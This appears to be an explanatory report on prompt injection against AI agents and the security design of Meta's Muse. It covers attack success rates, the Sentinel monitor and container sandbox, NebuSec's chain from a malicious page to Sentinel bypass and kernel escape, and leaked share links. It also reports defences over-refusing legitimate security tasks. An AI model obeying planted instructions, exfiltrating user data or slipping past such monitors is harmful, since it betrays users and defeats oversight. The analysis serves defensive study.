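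According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its GPT-6 Sol model was 97.13% robust against instructions hidden in outside content, which means roughly one attack in 35 succeeded. This result is not directly comparable with Gray Swan's figures. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark based on long business tasks, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has an interest in finding such attacks because it sells protection against them, but that does not invalidate the ones that succeeded.

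### Why a 1% success rate is not small

If k independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Attempts are independent if knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Real attempts are not quite independent. In Gray Swan's ART test, 1.0% of first attempts against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded. From that rate, the formula predicts a 9.6% success rate within ten attempts, and the measured rate was 9.4%. Within 100 attempts, it predicts 63%, but the measured rate was 45.5%.

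The formula overshoots because some goals are much easier for an attacker than others. In an extreme case, attacks on a model always succeed for one goal out of 100 and never for the other 99, so the success rate is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after a hundred. Real models lie between this case and one with fully independent attempts. Attacks achieve the easy goals early, and later attempts target the hard ones.

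Repeating an identical attack adds even less, since only the randomness in the model's answers can change the result. In the hard web research test, attacks succeeded 77.3% of the time on the first attempt and 90.0% of the time within five attempts. If the attempts were independent, at least one of the five would almost certainly succeed.

An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. In Meta's test with the standing-instruction files, the adaptive attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 on 1.5% of first attempts. The formula predicts a 7.3% success rate within five attempts, and the attacker's actual rate was 8.3%, although a difference that small could be chance.

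Even a small chance of hijacking any one personal agent matters, because an attacker can target many users. If an attacker emails 1,000 people whose agents each have a 1% chance of obeying, an average of ten agents will be hijacked, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But the agents may all run the same model and receive the same text, so one version of the email might work on nearly all of them and another on none. The attacker can open an account, test different versions on it, and send out only the one that works. A success rate averaged over many attacks can therefore understate the danger from the most effective ones.

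### Defences and their costs

The first defence is to train the model to ignore planted instructions. Developers show it many examples and reward it for carrying on with the user's task. This requires no extra program while the agent is running, but developers have to repeat the training as models and attacks change.

Ignoring every instruction in emails would protect an agent from planted ones, but it would also make the agent much less useful, because users sometimes want it to do what an email asks. If a hotel's email asks Anna to reply with her arrival time, she probably wants her agent to do it. If she says "do what my landlord's email asks", the agent has to follow the email's instructions to complete the task.

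A second defence is classifiers, separate programs (often smaller models) that look for planted instructions in incoming text or for dangerous actions the agent tries to take. Anthropic tested them in a web browser against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with the model alone, 7.6% with an older set of safeguards and 1.4% with an improved set.

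Safeguards helped less when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer screen. VentureBeat reports that attackers got through within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. If each attack had an independent 5% chance of getting past such a filter, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

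If one classifier checks incoming text and another checks outgoing actions, an attack has to get past both. The second classifier adds protection only if it catches attacks that the first misses. A planted request that reads like ordinary office business might get past both.

Classifiers also take computing time and block legitimate work. Meta's defences against hacking requests are a different kind of filter, but they block legitimate work too. In Meta's tests, Muse Spark alone refused 4.3% of legitimate security tasks that used tools. In the Meta AI chatbot, which has added defences, it refused 27.2% in its slower reasoning mode. Meta said those defences may be too aggressive.

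A third approach is to design the agent to separate trusted from untrusted input. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes two Microsoft techniques. Spotlighting isolates untrusted text so that the model can identify it, but the protection still depends on the model treating that text as untrusted. FIDES uses information flow control, in which ordinary software tracks where data came from and restricts what the agent may do with it, applying the same rules however persuasive the planted text is.

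One such design uses two models. The first receives only Anna's request and plans the steps. The second reads her emails but has no tools, and can only return details such as a date or a booking number. A sentence planted in an email could make the second model return a wrong date, but it could not add a step that searches for her password-reset emails.

An agent that fixes its plan before reading anything is less flexible. It can't easily respond to an email about a cancelled flight, because the email should change the plan. Developers have to decide in advance which kinds of outside information may trigger which actions, and make the agent stop for approval in all other cases. False information can also still mislead the agent. If a fake invoice contains the attacker's bank details, the agent can follow Anna's instructions exactly and pay the wrong person.

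OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Meta advises developers using Muse Spark 1.1 not to rely on the model alone. It recommends a strict list of permitted tools, an isolated workspace and a filter on outgoing traffic, which Sentinel provides in Muse.

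## How is Muse built to limit the damage from a hijacked agent?

Meta designed Muse assuming that an attacker may already control the agent. In his launch-day engineering post, Sheasha writes that any agent of this kind will make mistakes and that attackers will sometimes reach it through the data it reads. Meta trained the model to resist prompt injection, then built the rest of the system to limit the damage when that training fails.

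Some of this caution came from experience. Meta's staff had used Muse since early 2026, giving it access to their inboxes, calendars and a shell (a program that runs typed commands on a computer). Sheasha admits that letting it run unattended "didn't always work out as planned".

Muse is hard to confine because Meta wants it to build its own tools, write its own connectors, start extra agents to work in parallel, and edit itself. Meta put the safety rules in a separate part of the user's machine, where Muse has no permission to change anything. If the rules were among the files Muse can edit, an attacker could tell it to rewrite them.

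### One machine per user

Each user's virtual machine runs Linux and can compile programs and run scheduled jobs. The boundary around it mainly protects other users. If the garden centre's newsletter hijacks Anna's agent, the agent still can't open another user's files.

The boundary also protects Meta. Muse runs code for its users on Meta's servers, and an attacker who hijacks an agent may be able to choose that code. Linux Plumbers Conference's *BpfJailer* (2025), the summary of a talk on how Meta confines untrusted code, describes the company's network as flat, with few internal barriers, so untrusted programs run in the same space as sensitive ones. Meta put the untrusted code in very small virtual machines and restricted what each could reach. The talk predates Muse and doesn't mention it, but it shows why Meta needs a strong boundary around every user's virtual machine. *Meta Rushed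 to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company had to fix a flaw in that boundary shortly before launch, which could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal databases.

This boundary doesn't protect Anna from her own agent, because the agent is on the same machine as her data and passwords. Meta added a second boundary inside the machine to protect her from the agent.

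### The container

The agent runs in a container, a walled-off area of the virtual machine. The container holds the software that runs the agent, the user's workspace and files, and every tool Muse uses. Sheasha calls this setup "two isolated security domains on one box".

Linux's administrator account, called root, can normally read any file on a computer and stop any program. The container has its own root account, but the machine outside treats that account as an ordinary user. A hijacked agent could therefore take full control of the container, and delete everything in it, without gaining the right to open the credential store outside.

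Sheasha lists several further restrictions on the container.

| Restriction | Effect on a hijacked agent |
|---|---|
| A separate file system, with its own full copy of the Debian version of Linux | It can't browse the files outside, where Meta keeps the user's more sensitive data |
| A virtual network connection | Its traffic has to pass through the machine outside, which can inspect or stop it |
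| No permission to change network settings (`CAP_NET_ADMIN`) | It can't redirect its traffic to avoid inspection |
| No permission to examine other running programs (`CAP_SYS_PTRACE`) | It can't use this route to read secrets from another program's memory |
| No access to `io_uring`, a fast way for programs to ask the kernel to read and write data | It can't exploit flaws in a part of Linux that has had many of them |

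A container is a weaker barrier than a virtual machine. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, the core of the operating system, but a container uses the kernel of the machine it runs on. Muse's agent therefore shares a kernel with the programs that guard it, and a serious flaw in that kernel could let an attacker escape the container. Blocking `io_uring` and other system calls (requests from programs to the kernel) leaves an attacker fewer places to look for such a flaw.

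### What runs outside the container

Meta runs the services that protect the user as separate programs outside the container, because it expects the container to handle untrusted data.

One of these services, `hatch-safety`, is named after Hatch, Meta's internal name for Muse. It uses its own models and classifiers to inspect what the agent sends to the main language model and what comes back, looking for prompt injection and what Meta calls frontier risk, meaning severe harm that advanced models could help cause. A hijacked agent can't switch off these checks from inside the container, but they can miss attacks, as other classifiers can.

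Another service stores the user's passwords and access tokens. According to Meta, Muse can use these credentials without seeing them, including passwords that people type into Muse's browser themselves. Anthropic's general reason for designing agents this way is that credentials can't be extracted from a sandbox (a confined area such as Muse's container) if they never enter it. This holds whether the threat is an attacker, a careless user or a model that finds an unexpected way to finish its task.

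Vellum, which sells a competing assistant, says a program called `authd` keeps the real passwords and tokens, while the agent works with surrogates, which are placeholders with no value of their own. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, also reports that Muse uses surrogate tokens. Neither account is Meta's own documentation. Vellum has little reason to overstate a rival's security, but it could have misunderstood the details.

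Sentinel also runs outside the container. It controls Muse's access to the internet and to connected services, and the agent can't override it.

### Sending one email

Suppose Anna asks Muse to tell her hotel when she will arrive. She has connected her mailbox but hasn't given Muse permission to send this kind of email without asking her first.

1. The software in the container sends Anna's request to the language model on Meta's servers, along with the hotel's last email. The safety classifiers inspect this text and the model's reply.
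2. The model proposes an email, with a recipient, a subject and a message. The software turns the proposal into a request to Anna's mail service. Where the request needs her access token, it has only a placeholder.
3. The request reaches Sentinel, which looks for a policy that covers it. As Axios explains, Sentinel can allow the action, block it or send it to the user for approval. If Sentinel finds no policy that authorises the action, it asks the user, according to SiliconANGLE.
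4. Anna has no such policy for this email, so she gets an approval prompt. Muse can't send the message until she answers.
5. If she approves, Sentinel replaces the placeholder with the real token at the network boundary, the point where the request leaves the machine. This detail comes from Vellum.
6. The mail service accepts the token and sends the email. Anna can later find the action in Muse's audit trail, a record of what the agent has done and plans to do.

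The language model takes part only in the first two steps, before Sentinel adds the token. An attacker who manipulates the model into revealing Anna's token gets only the placeholder, which is useless on the attacker's computer.

But the attacker may not need the token. A planted instruction could tell the agent to search Anna's mailbox for a password-reset link and email it to a stranger. The agent would make both requests with the placeholder, and Sentinel would add the real token to each request it let through. Security engineers call this a confused deputy attack, in which someone without authority tricks a program into using its own. The agent could search the mailbox without asking Anna again, because she has already let Muse read her email. To send the link, it would need either her approval or an existing permission that covered the message.

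Hiding the token still limits how long an attack can last. A thief with a copy of the token can use Anna's mailbox from anywhere until she cancels the token or it expires. An attacker who can only give orders to her agent loses access when she disconnects the mailbox from Muse.

Sentinel's protection also depends on how it makes decisions. Meta's launch announcement calls it "a separate Sentinel agent", which could suggest a second language model, while SiliconANGLE describes a program that matches actions to policies. An attacker's wording can't create an exception to a fixed rule. A language model might flag an odd email that no rule forbids, but text planted in the email could mislead that model too.

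### What users can permit

Besides choosing between read and write access, users can set finer limits within a service. They can also restrict a permission to a particular service, task, transaction or period of time, according to Axios. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Limit | What Anna might allow | What a hijacked agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Use her calendar, but not her files | Read her appointments, or change them if she has allowed writing |
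| Task | Email the hotel about this trip | Send the hotel false or private information |
| Transaction | Buy one train ticket for up to $80 | Buy one wrong ticket |
| Time | Send email until Friday evening | Email anyone until then |

The time limit is the weakest of these on its own, since an attacker needs only a few seconds to send an email. It works better when Anna combines it with a limit on the recipient or the task. A time limit also ends permissions that people would otherwise forget to cancel.

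Meta executives told Axios that people may start approving actions without thinking if they have to approve every small one, so Muse lets previously authorised, lower-risk tasks go ahead and asks about more sensitive ones. This makes the agent less tiresome to use, but an attacker can exploit any permission that no longer triggers a prompt.

A limit is also stronger if the outside service enforces it. Suppose Anna's mail service issues Muse a read-only token. The service will then refuse to send an email for Muse, even if an attacker has disabled Sentinel. If the token also allows sending, her protection depends entirely on Muse's own rule against it. Meta's launch announcement doesn't explain which of these methods enforces a user's choice of read-only email.

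### After Muse reads a stranger's text

Muse applies stricter rules once the agent has read something an attacker could have written, according to Vellum. If one of the agent's programs takes in untrusted web content or other people's data, Sentinel marks the program as tainted. The program then loses its permission to use the network on its own, and a person has to approve its external actions.

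For example, Anna might let Muse send her travel plans to her sister without asking each time. If Muse has just read the garden centre's newsletter, it would still have to ask her. This check depends only on whether the agent has read something from outside, so Sentinel doesn't need to detect whether the newsletter is harmful.

This closely follows Meta's Rule of Two. Like Microsoft's FIDES, it restricts the agent based on where text came from, no matter how persuasive the text is.

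Vellum says that Sentinel does this tracking with eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel. Mathrubhumi reports that Sentinel watches system calls as well as outgoing traffic. A program must make a system call to the kernel to open a file or a network connection, so a monitor there can observe the request without relying on the program's own reports. This is useful because Muse writes programs that Meta has never inspected.

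Meta has used eBPF to restrict its internal AI agents too. The summary of another talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference describes a system that limits which domain names a program may look up, partly to stop attackers from using prompt injection to send data out. This helps because looking up a name can leak data even if the agent never opens the site, much as loading a picture's address can. It isn't clear from the talk whether Muse has this protection.

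Kernel monitoring can detect that a program received data from a website, but not which sentence changed the model's next decision. Sentinel therefore has to restrict everything the tainted program does, including actions unrelated to the website.

If every email from outside counts as untrusted, Muse will need approval for most of what it does after opening an inbox. If Meta treats some senders or websites as safe, Muse will ask for approval less often, but attackers could reach it through those accounts or sites. Vellum doesn't explain which sources Meta treats as untrusted.

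The mark also has to stay with the text when an agent summarizes or saves it. One of Muse's extra agents might read a web page and pass a summary to another agent that has never been online. Or Muse might save a sentence from the newsletter to its memory and read it again three weeks later. If the summary or saved sentence loses the mark, the agent that reads it can act on an attacker's words without the extra restrictions. Vellum's description covers programs that take in untrusted content directly, but not these cases.

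Vellum also reports that Muse's browser agent works from an accessibility tree, the simplified outline of a page that browsers produce for screen readers. This outline omits some kinds of hidden text, but it would normally include white text on a white background because screen readers ignore colour. It therefore wouldn't stop an instruction hidden that way.

### What the design does not promise

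Meta doesn't promise to prevent hijacking. Sheasha writes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", and that Meta expects its safety systems to make them much rarer and less damaging. His post describes Muse at launch, and he says Meta will change the design as threats change.

The design's main weakness is that Sentinel and the credentials are on the same virtual machine as the agent. An attacker who escaped from the container and gained root on the machine could read the real passwords and disable Sentinel without breaking out of the virtual machine. Kernel monitoring might not help, because an attacker who controls the kernel can also control the monitor.

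Meta could have put Sentinel and the credentials on separate servers, where a container escape wouldn't reach them. But a central store would hold millions of people's credentials, and one break-in could expose them all. In the present design, someone who breaks into Anna's machine gets only Anna's credentials. Keeping everything on one machine also suits the planned Muse Confidential VM.

The design protects passwords better than the contents of an inbox. Meta can keep Anna's password outside the container because Muse never needs to know it, but Muse has to read her emails, and it keeps notes about what it learns. In September 2026, the developer Peter James asked Muse to archive all the files it could see and send them to his Google Drive. He reports in *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem* (James, 2026) that Muse did so. The archive was 6.8 gigabytes when unpacked and appeared to include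 memory files, logs of the agent's work, system files, and Muse's internal documentation.

James was the user and had asked for the files, so nothing was stolen, but the export shows how much a hijacked agent could collect without leaving the container. The archive also contained SSH key files, which computers use to log in to one another. The keys may not have given access to anything valuable, but their presence is a reason to check whether every credential stays outside the container.

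Once an attacker controls the agent, the checks on outgoing traffic are the main protection for those memory files. They work less well when the user has approved the destination, because approving a destination doesn't mean the user wants a particular file sent there. For example, if Anna lets Muse save documents to a shared folder without asking, a hijacked agent could put her private notes there for everyone with access to read.

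Protecting the cloud machine doesn't protect the devices that control it. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) describes a flaw in Muse's Mac app that let malicious software on the computer capture the token used to control the agent. An attacker with that token can command Muse directly, without hiding instructions in an email, because Muse accepts the commands as the user's own.

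### The bug bounty

Meta ran a private bug bounty before launch and opened it to everyone on 8 September 2026. It pays up to $300,000 for a valid report, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

Meta's offer to pay for reports of prompt injection fits the assumption behind the design. The offer covers attacks on a single user, which gives researchers a reason to report them even when the attacks can't reach anyone else's data.

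A bounty also tests the finished product, which Meta's published attack success rates do not. Researchers can look for weaknesses in the apps, the connectors and Sentinel, and for ways to combine several small flaws. We can't tell from the number of reports how many flaws remain, because it also depends on how many people are looking and what they choose to disclose. The programme produced at least one serious finding within three weeks of the launch. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine.

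## Did Muse's protections hold when researchers attacked them?

Muse's protections held only in part. In November 2026, researchers got past every barrier inside a user's virtual machine, including Sentinel, but they did not get out of that machine to reach other users or Meta's systems. Meta's engineers were still fixing problems with the boundary around the machine in the last two weeks before launch.

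### Escapes from the virtual machine before launch

Muse's virtual machines run on KVM, the part of Linux that lets one physical server host many virtual machines. In a KVM escape, someone inside a virtual machine exploits a flaw in KVM to reach the server or other users' virtual machines on it.

Koebler reports that Meta's engineers found several vulnerabilities in the weeks before launch, and that at least one could have given an ordinary Muse user access to sensitive internal databases. That user wouldn't have needed to hijack anyone's agent, because every Muse user gets a machine on Meta's servers that can run code.

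Several of the flaws were in KVM, Linux's virtualisation software, and at least one was related to an exploit that became public in July. Other companies that use KVM would have had to deal with that one too. But Muse gave the public a new way to run code on Meta's servers, which made such flaws more urgent. In an internal post on 18 September, three senior infrastructure managers called hosting agents for the public "a fundamentally different paradigm".

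According to the post, "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes" helped prompt the repair effort, which began on 27 August, 12 days before launch. Several security teams worked nights and weekends, and the problem reached Zuckerberg. The teams reduced what agents could reach and limited which network addresses and ports Muse's host servers could connect to. If an attacker escapes and takes over a server, the network limits leave fewer other systems to attack from it.

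The managers wrote that the work took a "handful of weeks and weekends". Muse launched less than two weeks after the work began, so some of it probably continued after the launch.

A person Koebler calls only "a Meta source" was much more critical. The source said the company asked security teams for quick fixes that wouldn't delay the launch, and that the result was "half-baked protections being rushed out". The source also said many senior engineers think a massive data breach is inevitable.

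The internal post supports the source's account of the escapes and the rush, but not the claim that the fixes were poor. The prediction of a breach comes from one anonymous person's report of what colleagues believe. Koebler also notes that a security push like this isn't necessarily unusual before a major launch.

Meta told 404 Media, Koebler's outlet, that it was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private. In the same statement, as reported in Europa Press' *Meta corrigió vulnerabilidades halladas en su agente Muse con parches urgentes* (2026), Meta said it had strengthened Muse through extensive internal testing, simulated attacks and its bug bounty, and that this work was continuing. Meta didn't dispute the escapes in the statement or say how complete the repairs were on launch day.

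No one has reported data theft through these flaws. Meta reserves its top bug bounty payment for an escape from the virtual machine, so it must consider another escape possible.

### The flaw that led to a clearer warning

On 25 September, the technology news site The Information reported the bug bounty finding that came within three weeks of the launch, a flaw that could have exposed the emails and files on a user's virtual machine (summarised in Reuters, *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*, 2026). The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that people had downloaded Muse about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks.

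Meta initially graded the flaw SEV-2 in its internal incident report. This is the third-highest of five levels, and the company typically uses it for incidents with significant impact. The grade may reflect that the flaw exposed one user at a time rather than Meta's databases, though that would make little difference to a user whose mailbox an attacker had opened.

Meta responded by adding a clearer safety warning inside Muse. The company said an attack would typically succeed only if the user responded to a prompt or clicked through a warning, according to The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026). The article mentions malicious links as a possible route, but it discusses flaws in Muse's Mac app in the same passage, so it doesn't reliably show how this attack worked.

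A more prominent warning will stop some people from clicking, but it works only if users read it, and it doesn't remove the flaw. Neither article describes a software fix, though Meta may have made one without announcing it.

### NebuSec's malicious web page

The security company Nebula Security (NebuSec) uses automated tools to find flaws in widely used software. In 2026 it published several flaws in Chrome and the Linux kernel, which are closely related to software that Muse relies on. This record makes its work on Muse more credible. But NebuSec also publicly compares its tools with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so it benefits from the attention that a famous target brings.

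On 20 November, NebuSec published an attack on Muse that began with a single web page. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) describes it as a laboratory demonstration, not an attack on real users. Cornelißen's *Meta Muse* (2026), an article on the German site KIberblick, divides the attack into three steps.

Suppose Anna asks Muse to save a hotel's web page as a PDF, and an attacker controls the page.

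1. Muse opens the page in Chromium, the open-source browser from which Google builds Chrome. As Muse exports the page, a flaw in Chromium lets the page run the attacker's code inside Muse's container.
2. The code sends Anna's conversations and Muse's memories to the attacker's server. Sentinel should block this or ask Anna, but it misclassifies the outgoing requests and lets them through.
3. The code exploits a flaw in the Linux kernel to leave the container and gain root on Anna's virtual machine. It can now reach her saved files, the credential store and Sentinel itself.

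The page attacked the browser directly, so it didn't need prompt injection, in which the language model obeys a planted instruction. Training the model to ignore such instructions would not have stopped the code from running. Classifiers that inspect the text going to and from the model also don't check the browser for this kind of attack. Meta's attack success rates for Muse Spark don't measure this risk.

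An attacker would still have to get an agent to load the page. According to *ИИ больше нельзя верить*, a report by Antipov (2026) on the Russian site SecurityLab, the researchers got Muse to export their site's contents. A criminal might email Anna a link, or prepare a page likely to come up when an agent researches hotels. Prompt injection could help by causing the model to open or export a page that Anna never mentioned.

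Anna wouldn't have had to install anything on her phone or computer, and she wouldn't have seen an approval prompt. To her, the task could have looked like an ordinary PDF export.

### What each step gave the researchers

By the end of the second step, the researchers had already seriously breached the user's privacy without accessing a password. Code that took over the browser ran in the same container as the agent's files, including Muse's notes about the user and the people she knows. Sentinel should have kept those notes from getting out.

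The researchers could also change the memories and the conversation history. An attacker who can edit memory directly doesn't need to get the model to save a false preference, and the false entry would remain after the browser was repaired. A doctored conversation history would make it harder for Anna to find out what happened.

The kernel flaw could have made an attack last longer because it exposed the real access tokens, and an attacker can use a copied token without going through Muse. Root access also let the researchers send traffic that bypassed Sentinel, so they no longer relied on its errors.

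The Hacker News writes that the attack could extend to the stored credentials, and Antipov writes that an attacker could potentially access the secrets of connected services. Neither describes the researchers using a stolen token to sign in to a connected account.

Antipov reports that NebuSec's kernel exploits succeeded more than 99.9% of the time in its own tests. Reliability matters because a failed kernel exploit can crash the machine, which may alert the defender. A criminal would also have to get through the earlier steps of the attack.

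When James got Muse to export its files in September, one of Muse's messages included a claim about escaping the container. James labelled the claim unverified and did not demonstrate an escape. The message was poor evidence because a language model can easily write something false about the system it runs on. NebuSec's account, by contrast, is based on working exploits.

### The limits of the demonstration

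The researchers did not reach the server beneath the virtual machine or any other user's machine. Antipov writes that they were unable to, while The Hacker News says only that they did not. If they tried hard, this is good evidence that the boundary Meta had been repairing since August held; otherwise, it is weak evidence.

The boundary was important because NebuSec's attack stopped at the point where an attacker could start a KVM escape. An attacker with root on Anna's machine and a working escape could have reached the server and perhaps other users. There's no evidence that anyone ever had both.

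NebuSec says it reported its findings to Muse's team and that the team fixed all the exploits before publication. According to The Hacker News, Meta had not publicly confirmed the fixes or commented on the research by 21 November. Cornelißen also found no confirmation a day later, and on 24 November Antipov still attributed the claim that the exploits were fixed to the researchers. No public comment from Meta has come to light since.

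NebuSec's statement that Meta fixed the flaws is fairly credible, because NebuSec could rerun its exploits and has nothing obvious to gain from saying the flaws were fixed. But a failed exploit shows only that one attack no longer works. Outsiders can't tell whether Meta corrected how Sentinel classifies requests in general or just blocked the requests NebuSec used.

It's also unknown whether anyone else found the same flaws first. Muse had been public for more than ten weeks when NebuSec published, and neither NebuSec nor Meta has said when each fix went in. According to The Hacker News, NebuSec didn't say in its write-up whether anyone accessed user data before then. Antipov says nobody has presented evidence of attacks on real users. Victims would have had little to notice, so the best evidence would be in Meta's network records.

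### Did every control work as designed?

NebuSec said that each of Muse's controls worked as designed, even though the attack succeeded at every stage. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that Sentinel misclassified requests.

| Control | What it should do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Keep a hijacked agent away from the programs that guard it | Confined the browser attack until the researchers exploited the kernel |
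| Sentinel | Block risky outgoing traffic or ask the user about it | Let conversations and memories out without asking |
| Credential store | Keep real passwords and tokens away from the agent | Became reachable once the researchers had root |
| Virtual machine | Keep a break-in away from other users and Meta's systems | The researchers did not get out |

NebuSec's statement is reasonable for the container, the credential store and the virtual machine. After taking over the browser, the researchers still needed a second, unrelated flaw in Linux to get Anna's passwords, and a container can't be expected to hold when the kernel that enforces it has a serious flaw.

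For Sentinel, the statement is true only in a narrow sense. The researchers hadn't yet disabled it, and the requests passed through it as Meta intended, but it made the wrong decision about them. Sheasha had promised a system that would "limit the potential damage" from an agent under attack, and sending a user's private conversations to a stranger's server is the damage Sentinel was meant to prevent. Sentinel failed before the researchers had root access, so the kernel flaw doesn't explain the failure.

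The failure also raises doubts about whether Sentinel is as strict as Vellum reports with programs that have read untrusted text, since a browser that has just loaded an attacker's page is clearly one of them. Vellum's description may be incomplete, or Meta may have exempted the browser.

Some exception would be hard to avoid, because a browser can't load a page without using the network. If Anna had to approve every picture and script, she would soon stop using Muse. Sentinel therefore has to distinguish ordinary page requests from those that carry stolen text, and the two can look very similar. Public accounts of the attack don't specify which requests Sentinel misclassified.

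Cornelißen repeats NebuSec's statement but concludes more harshly that the researchers broke each layer separately and that no layer made up for the failure of the one before. This conclusion fits the evidence better.

### Barriers that share one kernel

The separation between Muse's agent and its protections depends on the kernel they share. The kernel controls which files are visible inside the container, what the container's root account can do outside it, and where the container's network traffic goes, so NebuSec only had to break the kernel to reach the credential store, the saved files and Sentinel.

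Counting the layers can therefore give a false sense of safety. Suppose three barriers each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But if all three depend on the same kernel, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker has a working exploit for it, the chance of losing all three is at least 1%, which is 10,000 times higher. These percentages are invented, but the reasoning applies to any barriers with a shared weak point.

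Serious kernel flaws can also go unnoticed for a long time. In July 2026, Nebula Security published GhostLock, a flaw that had been in every major version of Linux since 2011. An attacker needs no special privileges to trigger it. Nebula built an exploit for it that was 97% stable and could escape from containers, and published other kernel exploits in April and August. Nothing public connects any of these flaws to the attack on Muse.

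Meta had limited the container's access to the kernel to reduce this risk, so the researchers must have found a flaw in something the container could still reach. Blocking more would leave less to attack, but Muse needs a large part of the kernel's features to compile programs, run a browser and start other agents.

Cornelißen points out that a control outside the virtual machine is harder to bypass. An attacker with root access to Anna's virtual machine could not switch off a filter on another computer, although the filter might still misclassify its input. Moving the credentials out of the virtual machine as well would protect them from a container escape, but could put every user's credentials in one place.

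Meta could instead give each user a second, smaller virtual machine for Sentinel and the credentials. This second machine would have its own kernel, so a flaw in the agent's kernel would not directly expose it. An attacker would need a KVM escape or a flaw in the connection between the two machines. Meta would have to pay for the extra computing power for every user, and most users pay nothing. The pre-launch repairs also show that virtual machines can fail.

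Running the browser on a separate machine would address an earlier part of the attack. If Muse exported pages on a temporary machine that held none of Anna's files, a flaw in Chromium would give an attacker the hotel's page and little else. This would protect Anna less on sites where she is signed in, because the browser needs her sessions.

Cornelißen recommends that developers who keep credentials on the same machine as the agent store only those for accounts the agent needs, with few permissions and short expiry times. He also advises them to update every tool that opens outside content as promptly as they would a browser, and to test agents with malicious files and pages as well as malicious prompts. Those tests should include side features such as export and preview, since NebuSec got into Muse through a tool for making PDFs.

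## How did Muse users' data become exposed without a break-in to the cloud machine?

Muse users' data became exposed through the Mac app and the links for sharing what Muse had made. In September 2026, the Mac security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that malicious software on a Mac could take control of its owner's Muse. In October, the security company Claroc showed that strangers could find thousands of shared pages without guessing their addresses. Neither had to defeat Sentinel or escape from a container, as NebuSec later did.

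### A link that works like a password

When a user shares something from Muse, Meta puts it on a web page and gives them a link to send. According to Human Resources Director's *Meta Muse AI stops sharing feature as corporate leaks exposed* (2026), Meta's help page says that anyone with the link can see a shared chat and that the link doesn't expire. The recipient doesn't need an account. Muse shares only by link, so users had no stricter option, such as naming the people who could open the page.

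Many services share documents this way. The link works like a password, so it has to be hard to guess and stay private among the people who receive it.

Muse's links met the first condition. Each contained the conversation's title and a random identifier. Claroc's invented example starts with `home-sale-budget-9f21c8a3`. If each of the eight characters after the title can be a digit or a letter from a to f, there are 16^8, or about 4.3 billion, possible combinations. A stranger who knew the title would have to try about half of them on average. Claroc agreed that Muse's real identifiers were long enough to resist guessing.

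### How the links became public

A web address has a host name, which identifies the site, and often a path, which identifies a page on it. Meta put the title and the identifier in the host name. Suppose Anna shares her home-sale budget with her brother, and he opens the link.

1. His browser needs the numerical address of the computer that holds the page. It sends the host name to a server in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns the number. This is called a DNS lookup.
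2. A passive DNS service may observe the lookup and save the host name in a searchable archive. Security teams use these archives to trace phishing sites and other attacks.
3. The browser contacts Meta's computer, sets up an encrypted connection and asks for the page.

A path normally travels only in the third step, where encryption hides it from outsiders. The host name goes out in the first step, so a single visit by Anna's brother could put both the subject of her page and the secret part of its address in an archive.

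Claroc searched a commercial archive for the domain that Muse uses for shared content, which the researchers wrote "took one query". After removing unrelated scanning activity, they had more than 6,800 host names, according to TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026). Each name contained everything they needed to rebuild the link, and the titles often revealed a page's subject before anyone opened it.

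A longer identifier wouldn't have helped, because an archive can copy a hundred characters as easily as eight. Claroc summed this up as "a hostname is not a secret". Klaehn (2026), in *Blinded address lookup*, makes the same point about the public keys in Iroh, a tool for connecting devices. A key has about 2^251 possible values, so guessing one is practically impossible, but the operators of the relay servers that pass on Iroh's traffic can see the keys of the devices that connect to them.

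Meta had used a `robots.txt` file to ask search engines and AI companies' crawlers to stay away from the shared pages. Crawlers can ignore such a file, and it has no effect on DNS services. Claroc also found more than 75 saved Muse pages on urlscan, a public website scanner, according to an October article by Cornelißen.

Giving each page its own host name can improve security because browsers treat different host names as different sites. This helps stop code on one page from reading another page's data, which is relevant because Muse can build pages that run code. But the host name doesn't need to contain a readable title, and the site can still check separately who is allowed to open the page. Cornelißen advises developers to put identifiers in the path and leave titles out of web addresses entirely. For real protection, he recommends a login, an expiry date or access that the user can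 cancel.

### What was on the pages

Claroc opened a few hundred of the pages. Most were harmless, such as small companies' offers and event calendars. Claroc described six sensitive pages by type and withheld all names, titles and links. The last column below lists possible misuses, none of which Claroc observed.

| Shared page | What it contained | What a stranger could do with it |
|---|---|---|
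| Notes for an executive-search call with an AI lab | The lab's internal contact and the time of the call | Reveal a confidential job search |
| A marketing company's revenue review | Internal figures, marked for the chief executive | Pass them to a competitor |
| A small-business owner's loan application | The amount requested | Pose as the lender and ask for a fee |
| A to-do list | A bank's fraud warning, part of an account number, transaction details | Call as the bank's fraud department and quote real details |
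| A property investor's report | Addresses, mortgage amounts, income and returns | Write a convincing false invoice or loan offer |
| A workplace holiday calendar | The names of dozens of employees and the weeks they would be away | Impersonate an absent employee |

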